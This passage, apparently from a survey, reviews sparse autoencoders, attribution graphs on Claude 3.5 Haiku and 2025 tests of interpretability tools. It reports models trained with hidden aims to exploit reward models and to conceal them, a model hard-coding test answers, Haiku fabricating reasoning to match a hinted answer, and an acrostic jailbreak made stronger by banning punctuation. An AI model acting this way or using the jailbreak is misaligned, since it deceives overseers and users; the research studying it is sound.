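A stricter test would replace the features' real values with values predicted from their labels, then measure how much worse the model gets. This would penalise both kinds of error. But Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that predicting 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000. At those prices, the full list for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost $4 million to $8 million per text. Gao and colleagues ran a cheaper version on GPT-2 small, with word patterns in place of English descriptions. These patterns explained more of the model than a weak baseline based on pairs of adjacent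 tokens.

Automatic labelling therefore makes the list of features readable, but the labels still need checking. They work well as an index, when a person checks the few entries that matter. They are much weaker evidence that no feature in the list is dangerous, because nobody checks the entries whose labels sound harmless.

### What the lists miss

The list of features omits part of every model's activity. Autoencoder reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer missed up to 35% of the variance, and the missing part may be important. Larger autoencoders reduce the error, but Gao and colleagues found that it seemed to be approaching a limit above zero. The remaining error might be noise or structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture.

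Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a list of features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest list. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when it appeared roughly once every N tokens, where N was the number of active features. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a list of about a billion active features to have an even chance, some 80 times as many as the largest list had. The researchers thought they might be orders of magnitude short of a complete list, and that completing it with current methods would take more computing power than training the model had. A July 2024 update in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* discusses the problem of "dark matter".

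A list of features can still capture a concept that has no feature of its own. Features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But a person who searched the list for New York City would find no feature for it, and could similarly miss a dangerous idea that the model builds from harmless parts.

The number of features in a list also affects what each one means. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest list for Claude 3 Sonnet became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it can reveal finer distinctions. In the one-layer model, a single base64 feature split into three, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and an at first puzzling third for base64 that encodes readable text. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a short list might summarize a long one. But for safety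 work, splitting means that there may be no single deception feature to monitor or switch off, and suppressing one fragment may leave the others working.

Feature absorption is harder to notice, and it happens because it reduces the autoencoder's sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "city" and "Paris" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and both are active whenever the text mentions Paris. An autoencoder with one feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ on those texts. If the Paris feature instead learns the sum of the two directions, it can reproduce the same activations by itself. The sum has length √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The city feature then stays inactive for Paris but responds normally to Rome and Berlin. TopK also favors absorption, because the combined feature uses one of the limited places instead of two.

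Someone who reads the texts that activate the city feature will see only cities and have no reason to suspect an exception. A deception feature could likewise fail to activate on one common kind of deception because a more specific feature had absorbed it. Barez and colleagues list absorption among the main failures of sparse autoencoders.

Another problem is that two autoencoders that differ only in their seeds, the numbers that fix their random starting weights, can learn different features from the same activations. One reason is that many lists of features reconstruct the activations about equally well, and training settles on one of them partly by chance. Features that reappear under many seeds are probably better evidence about the model than features that appear only once. Bricken and colleagues were somewhat reassured to find similar features in separate models, but that doesn't show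 that the rest of each list is equally dependable.

Researchers can't simply train the autoencoder to avoid these faults, because its loss measures accuracy and sparsity, not whether its features match the ones the model uses. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate feature to every possible set of activations. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but the list of features would explain nothing.

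Finally, each of these lists covers only one point in the model. Templeton and colleagues suspected that large models spread many features over several layers, since little in training favors keeping a feature in one layer. Reading from the residual stream helps with features spread over the earlier layers, but an autoencoder halfway through the model can't properly capture a feature that later layers have yet to complete. Its list also doesn't show which features caused others.

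## Early 2025: Tracing circuits in a commercial model

In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published a way to trace how features influence one another, and tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, which produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features or the output on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses the method to study nine kinds of behaviour in Haiku, as well as a variant of the model with a hidden goal.

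### How to build an attribution graph

The features come from a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder reads the input to an MLP and predicts its output. Its features can therefore stand in for the MLP's neurons, which lets researchers follow an influence through the layer. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

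*fᵢ* = JumpReLU(*eᵢ* · *x*)

*ŷ* at layer *L* = sum of *fᵢ* · *dᵢ*(*L*) over every feature *i* that reads from layer *L* or earlier

Here *x* is the residual stream where feature *i* reads it, *eᵢ* determines what activates the feature, and *dᵢ*(*L*) is the direction it adds at layer *L*. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training reduces the squared difference between *ŷ* and the real MLP outputs, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

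Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder at each layer gave a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But it also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other, and if the original model has that loop, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism. It is also unclear how much accuracy transcoders gain over autoencoders, because published comparisons rank the two differently, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

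With a trained transcoder, the researchers go through these steps:

1. Replace the output of every MLP with the transcoder's prediction. The result is called the replacement model.
2. Choose a prompt, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each token and layer. These corrections are called error nodes.
3. Fix the attention weights, and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream, at the values they had when the original model read the prompt.
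4. Calculate the direct influence of each active feature on every later feature and on the output.
5. Remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output.
6. Group features that play similar roles, by hand.
7. Change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the third step, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It is built to do so, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

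When the attention weights and scaling factors are fixed, only multiplication and addition remain between one feature and the next, so one feature's influence on another is its activation times a single weight. In an example with invented numbers, a Dallas feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the Texas feature's input. If a "state" feature contributes 0.6 and an error node 0.4, the total input is 3, two-thirds of it from Dallas. Error nodes have no inputs, so the part of the influence that comes from them can't be traced back any further.

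The researchers decide what to remove from a graph by adding up influence over paths of every length. If a "say Austin" feature supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin", and a Texas feature supplies half of the input to "say Austin", the path through both counts for 30%. If *A* is the matrix of direct shares, the total is *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but a graph can still have hundreds of nodes.

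Grouping features is partly a matter of judgement. In one prompt about an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods was good enough.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", to which it gives a probability of 98%. It could have memorised the answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph has these main edges:

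- Features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activate features for Texas.
- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital.
- The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin".
- The Texas and "say a capital" features also raise that logit directly.
- The Dallas features have a direct edge to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas.

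The graph therefore contains both the two-step route and a shortcut. To test the graph, the researchers intervened on Haiku itself, setting one group of features at a time to minus two times its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku's most likely answers became other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

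In a stricter test, the researchers found the California features on a matching prompt about Oakland, then activated them on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features. The table gives the result and four similar ones from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

| Features that replaced Texas | Strength, as a multiple of normal | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento, 97% |
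| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria, 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople, 93% |

This is good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate step. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model gave the capital of whichever place the researchers substituted. The first two rows are more convincing than the others, because features at eight times their normal strength may have effects that they don't have in ordinary use. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that interventions need to be this strong because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

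### Choosing the rhyme first

Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features, which then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

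Just before the last word, Haiku gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break raised "habit" to 95%. The plan also affected the earlier words in the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

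The injections alone wouldn't show that the model plans, since the line break might just be a place where the model is easy to influence. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a stress test on open models, similarly requires that features for the planned word also be active before the line begins. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

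The finding is indirectly relevant to safety. If a model can select an ending before writing towards it, someone who reads only the text so far may not know how it will end. However, planning a rhyme is a very modest form of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) links this kind of planning to model size, and *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes ways to measure it in rhymes and question answering.

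### A sum and a false explanation

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses several routes at once. One estimates that the answer is near 92. Another finds the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Together they give 95. Haiku's method is closer to a collection of shortcuts than to the single trigonometric method Nanda and colleagues had found in their small network.

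Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model were adding two numbers ending in 9. The reverse experiment gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The last-digit feature also appeared in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. Replacing it with a feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

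When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added the numbers, it said it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, as taught in schools. This explanation was false but not necessarily dishonest, because the model learned to explain sums from text written by people and developed its own way of doing them during training. A model's account of its reasoning can therefore be false even when it is fluent and plausible.

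Another case bears more directly on safety. The researchers gave Haiku a problem requiring the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote out steps that led to 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the suggested answer. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning to match. On an easier problem requiring the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root correctly whatever the hint.

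An overseer who relies on written reasoning would want to catch this. But Lindsey and colleagues had a clear guess about what they would find, and they could have exposed the model's dependence on the hint just by varying it. The graph added an account of the steps, but it didn't explain why the model used the hint, because that depended on attention.

The method also helped explain an attack on the model's safety training. The prompt hid a request for bomb-making instructions by spelling "bomb" with the first letters of other words. Haiku put the letters together only as it wrote them, so it didn't detect the request in time to refuse. It gave some information before refusing at the start of the next sentence. The graph linked this refusal to features for new sentences, which suggested that Haiku might take longer to refuse if it wrote without sentence breaks. Telling it to use no punctuation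 made the attack somewhat more effective. Developers could use such findings to anticipate variants of an attack, although this one comes from a single prompt.

### A model with a secret aim

The case most relevant to safety was a variant of Haiku that Sam Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training documents described a fictional study of these flaws, which included a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit flaws that this further training hadn't covered, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models.

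Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the flaws described in the study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one when they presented the same questions without the conversation format. Training had apparently tied the model's secret aim to its role as an assistant, so the aim was present whatever the user asked about.

Suppressing this feature and several related ones changed the model's behaviour. The probability that it added an unrequested verse about its own poem fell from 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, it had told users in 42% of samples to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime, and in about 56% to vote. These figures fell to 6% and zero. Chocolate was a different case because the model had a separate, stronger habit of suggesting it for any recipe, but suppressing the features did change its choice of soup ingredient from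 chocolate to vegetables.

This shows that a graph can connect a hidden aim to the odd behaviour it causes, even when the model's answers don't reveal the aim. But the researchers knew the aim in advance, so their task was much easier than a blind audit. The model had also learned the aim from documents that stated it explicitly, and the transcoder was trained on the same documents. An aim that developed gradually, without any document describing it, might not have such a convenient feature.

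### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even for those prompts the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does.

Much of the rest is missing because the transcoder is inaccurate. Its average reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%. In an 18-layer research model, where the error was 11.5%, the replacement model without corrections chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. On one prompt, 61% of the influence on the research model's output could be traced back to the prompt's words, and the other 39% came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each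 layer, only 37% could be traced back to the words of the same prompt.

The method works even less well on unusual text. When the researchers disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request. People who attack models often use strange text, so the method may be weakest on the inputs safety researchers most need to understand.

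A graph can also match the model's output but be wrong about the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the original research model and in its corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. On 20 prompts, a feature's influence in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing it, which is high enough for graphs to suggest experiments but not to replace them. With attention fixed, changing a feature will almost automatically have the predicted effect on the features it connects to directly, so that result is weaker evidence for the graph than correctly predicted effects on later features and the output.

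The largest gap in the graphs is that they don't explain attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Elhage and colleagues had explained that step in a two-layer model in 2021, using induction heads. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. For one about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

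The graphs also show only active features, but sometimes the explanation depends on why a feature is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations, and familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport an invented person called Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responds that it can't identify it, but when the researchers activated its features for known answers, it named a sport. To explain a false answer like this, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, and they found that mechanism only by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

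Analysing the graphs is also slow. A trained person can often see a graph's main mechanism in ten minutes and the overall picture in one to two hours, but experiments take more time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) similarly estimates a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one output token on one prompt. At an hour and a half per graph, analysing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about nine months of full-time work.

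Researchers can't easily combine these graphs into a general account of the model. In principle, the transcoder's weights show how features connect on any prompt, but many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together. Feature splitting adds to the difficulty. Haiku completed 12 prompts with "during", but no single feature for saying "during" was active on all 12.

Lindsey and colleagues warned against exaggerating the method's readiness for safety audits, and said that finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%. If an audit would catch a quarter of dangerous models and never flag a safe one, a clean result lowers that estimate only to 7.7%.

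### Open tools and a larger question

In May 2025 Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library that lets outside researchers make attribution graphs for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project, working with Decode Research. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) presented the library in *Circuit-Tracer*. Users can also change features and observe the output, but they need an already trained transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers software for training one.

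Other researchers tried to reduce the labour involved and move beyond single prompts. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) returned to the Dallas example and changed the places in the prompt, such as replacing Dallas with Oakland. In the early layers, 64% of the features carried over, while late features were specific to the answer. Parts of a circuit may therefore be reusable, which would save time on similar prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended circuit tracing to FLUX.1, an image-generation model, and tested replacing 32 MLPs with transcoders at the same time.

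In July 2025 Anthropic published a method that explains attention in terms of interactions between features and adds the results to the graphs. This addresses the graphs' most serious omission but makes them more complicated. An attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each of two tokens, so with 235 active features at each token, a single head has about 55,000 possible pairs. Anthropic also used a toy model to study how transcoders can get the mechanism wrong, and tried an alternative called a sparse mixture of linear transforms.

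The 2025 results on scale were mixed. Haiku, the more capable model, had more precise addition features than the 18-layer model and shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages. But its transcoder had almost twice the error, despite having three times as many features. Training a transcoder also takes much more compute for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated 210 hours on one H100 processor for a model with two billion parameters and 3,844 hours, about 18 times as much, for one with nine billion.

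A developer of a large commercial model could probably afford the computing. The harder problems are the hours people spend interpreting results and the three-quarters of prompts that gave little insight, and open tools for smaller models solve neither. Haiku was also Anthropic's lightweight model, and the prompts were short. Anthropic said both the method and the way people make sense of its results would have to improve before the method could handle the thousands of words models write when they reason at length.

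## 2025: Interpretability tested against simpler methods

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for a kind of brain scan that would have a high chance of revealing whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power, and how it is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training. He would "bet strongly" on such a scan within five to ten years, but he worried that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

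Amodei didn't define "reliably" or "most", so a tool that consistently caught only 60% of problems would arguably meet the goal. He also admitted that knowing a model's features and circuits doesn't by itself reduce any risk. In 2025, several groups tested whether this knowledge was useful, usually by comparing interpretability tools with simpler methods for the same tasks.

### Four teams look for a hidden aim

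Amodei's own evidence was an auditing game, the kind of exercise Hubinger had recommended in 2022. Sam Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model that secretly exploited flaws in reward models, the same aim that Lindsey and colleagues traced in their variant of Haiku. The teams didn't know the aim, but three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei reports that some teams used interpretability tools productively.

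This game was the blind test that the work with attribution graphs had lacked. But with only four teams and one model, it can't show how much sparse autoencoders contributed, since a team that used one might have succeeded without it. Marks later wrote in an online discussion that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, had proved a good baseline in the game. An auditor can use it on the training documents without looking inside the model. The game is therefore good evidence that auditors can find a planted aim, though it only weakly supports the claim that they need sparse autoencoders to do it.

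### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. They wanted a task that people would care about even if they had no interest in interpretability. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible.

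The training data had 4,046 requests, some harmful and some harmless. The researchers disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, such as instructions to play a role. They also made harmless requests that looked harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous instruction contained. They tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless rewrites absent from the training data.

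They expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to do better on the unfamiliar requests than an ordinary linear probe, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring above 0.999. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training data properly. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

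The researchers also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the real activations for familiar requests, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information that mattered mainly when requests were disguised in new ways.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless training requests contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the main comparison, which made it slightly unfair to the autoencoder because the ordinary probe also benefited from the cleaner data. The team nevertheless gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, an early step towards what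 Nanda later called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

### A hundred more tasks

Harmful intent might just be a bad task for autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried 113 tasks, from recognising the names of basketball players to spotting ungrammatical sentences. They concentrated on difficult conditions, where a ready-made list of concepts ought to help most. Some probes had as few as two training examples, while others had very few positive examples or had up to half their training labels wrong.

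Most of the comparisons imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. If autoencoder probes are useful, adding them to the options should improve the final result. With plenty of good data, the practitioner would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without them. Adding them didn't meaningfully improve results under the difficult conditions either.

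The researchers also changed the test data for eight tasks, for example by translating it. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 on French text because it was inactive on the French phrase. A reader could not have predicted this from the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms".

Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes in 2024, and Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why. Their own autoencoder probes beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets when they read only the last token of a text, and on 19.6% when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. The ordinary probes still read only one token in that second comparison. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come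 from limiting them to one token.

### Steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in a model and for steering its responses towards them, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. A language model scored each steered response 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, answering the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method gets no credit for making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

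| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (maximum = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
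| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

For steering, "asking" means adding a prompt that tells the model to include the concept.

The autoencoder was worse at detecting concepts than a program that counts words, even though all the concepts came from the automatic labels of its own features. Bad labels explain much of this. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a feature instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering didn't improve at all, so better labels alone wouldn't have been enough. The ordinary probe was excellent at detection but almost useless for steering, which shows that a direction can reveal a concept without providing control over it.

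Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to autoencoders. They used a supervised procedure to select and label features, and got close to LoRA's performance. That is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison. Needing supervision also makes autoencoders somewhat less appealing, because they are supposed to find concepts without it.

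Prompting has an advantage on this benchmark because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It would be much less useful against a model that conceals information.

### Why the ordinary probe wins

A linear probe learns from labelled examples of exactly what its developers want to detect. An autoencoder learns its features before anyone has chosen a target. It also loses information. Let *w* be the direction that an ordinary probe has learned, and let *r* be the part of the activations *x* that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Apart from a constant, the probe's score is

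*w* · *x* = *w* · *b* + *f*₁(*w* · *d*₁) + *f*₂(*w* · *d*₂) + … + *w* · *r*

where *fᵢ* is the activity of feature *i* and *dᵢ* is its direction, as in the earlier description of autoencoders. A probe on the reconstruction loses the last term. A probe on 20 features also loses every feature outside those 20.

A hypothetical example shows why this could matter more when the data change. Suppose an ordinary probe gives a harmful request a score of 10. Five strong features contribute 1 each, a hundred weak ones contribute 4 in total, and the unreconstructed part contributes 1. If a new jailbreak makes two of the strong features inactive, the ordinary probe's score falls from 10 to 8, a 20% loss. The score from a probe that uses only the five strong features falls from 5 to 3, a 40% loss.

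None of this proves that the features are wrong. People may judge a request harmful by weighing many considerations, in which case the model might have no single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was the problem or whether the autoencoder had missed a concept that the model does have. They became less sure that even a perfect autoencoder would beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data. Marks went further, arguing that their experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, which isn't really a claim about autoencoders.

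### When nobody knows what to look for

In all of these comparisons, the researchers named the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think this explains the disappointing results, because a list of features is most useful for suggesting problems that nobody has thought of. A feature that is too unreliable to detect problems may still suggest a useful idea, because people can check the idea directly. For example, one group used autoencoder features to study what makes people click on news headlines, and found more statistically significant hypotheses than they did with topic models or by asking a language model.

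The question marks in DeepMind's data were a clue of this kind. Kantamneni and colleagues found another in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature that separated the two groups responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI text ended with a full stop more often. However, they could find the same clue by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it was most active. The autoencoder still had some advantage, since it can separate patterns that a probe would combine into one direction.

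Those researchers had two labelled groups to compare, which an auditor looking for an unknown aim usually lacks. *AuditBench* comes closer to the auditor's situation. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as encouraging users to become emotionally attached or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

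The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Success rose to 58.0% with the best addition, in which another language model wrote many different passages of plain text for the model under investigation to continue. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. White-box tools as a group raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

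Individual cases are only slightly more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by conversation and in eight of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have followed up the clue, so the low success rate partly reflects the agent.

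Peng and colleagues are probably right about why autoencoders do worse than simpler methods when the target is known. But their explanation doesn't show that autoencoders do better when the target is unknown, because black-box methods can also find unexpected things.

Marks thought that discovering unexpected problems accounted for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He was more interested in cases where people know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its overseer believes will give the same answers whenever the overseer is right. If overseers can't tell when they are wrong, they can't label the examples that would separate the two models. Someone who understood the models' features might still be able to tell them apart. Marks and colleagues had used a classifier's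 features to remove its reliance on gender without labelled examples of gender, but deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Another participant in the discussion doubted that creating the necessary data would often be impossible if people put as much effort into it as interpretability takes.

### The critics

In May 2025 two essays drew broader conclusions from this record. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) called for fewer resources for the field. They compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. It must leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases where systems tend to be most dangerous. They argued that if a short explanation were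 enough, a much smaller model should have been able to do the same job.

They then reviewed a decade of methods that had attracted excitement and later run into trouble, including pictures of what activates a neuron, circuit analysis of the Chinchilla model, and sparse autoencoders. They concluded that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent".

The argument about length is strong against a complete explanation that a person could understand, but much weaker against an audit that looks for one hidden aim. The point about rare cases applies to both. For example, a short label can hide the fact that a feature recognises living rooms only in English.

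Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and doesn't try to explain individual neurons or circuits. But one of its methods, linear artificial tomography, did no better than autoencoders at steering in *AxBench* and only slightly better at detection. The comparison of average activations did better at both tasks, but was still far behind prompting at steering. If losing to a simple baseline is a reason to cut funding, that reason also applies to parts of representation engineering. Representation engineering also reads and changes a model's internals, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's disagreement with other interpretability researchers is largely about which level to study.

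In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said he had become less confident that anyone could predict which level of analysis would be useful, and thought the field should try several. To illustrate why small-scale study can matter, he said that many cancer treatments depend on understanding cells, which are tiny compared with a person.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda rejected an argument he had once accepted, that interpretability offers a path to highly reliable safeguards because a deceptive model could fake its answers more easily than its thoughts. He thought this argument applied a strict standard to behavioural tests but not to interpretability. He argued that superposition and the errors in current tools would prevent confident conclusions even if models never tried to hide anything, and that proving a model contains no deceptive mechanism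 would be very hard.

A reader suggested getting around this by understanding 99.9% of a model and running only that part, which would leave out any deception in the rest. Another reader replied that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20–50% of even the small parts of models they covered. Nanda added that an autoencoder's reconstruction could carry information missing from its labels, so a deceptive mechanism might survive in the part that researchers thought they understood.

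Nanda's conclusion was much milder than his title. He wanted interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards, a role in which it helps only if it catches things the others miss. If behavioural tests catch 80% of deceptive models, an interpretability tool catches 50%, and their failures are independent, only 10% of deceptive models get past both. If the tool catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway, 20% still get through. Nanda suggested a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough definition of "highly reliable". Three independent safeguards that each caught 90% would reach that figure, but a model clever enough to fool one of them may well fool the others.

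### One method or the whole aim?

The newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay says that DeepMind was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. The version on the AI Frontiers site says that DeepMind was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, which matches DeepMind's own announcement. The difference matters because most of the new evidence in 2025 was about sparse autoencoders.

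For monitoring, the evidence may favour reading a model's internals. A probe on a model's activations performed best in DeepMind's comparison, and Smith and colleagues thought such probes could already monitor frontier models with little compute. Marks objected that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability, since nobody has to understand the direction it finds. By that definition, the result is a defeat for interpretability as a whole. A developer who needs a working monitor can use the probe under either definition, but its success isn't evidence that anyone understands the model.

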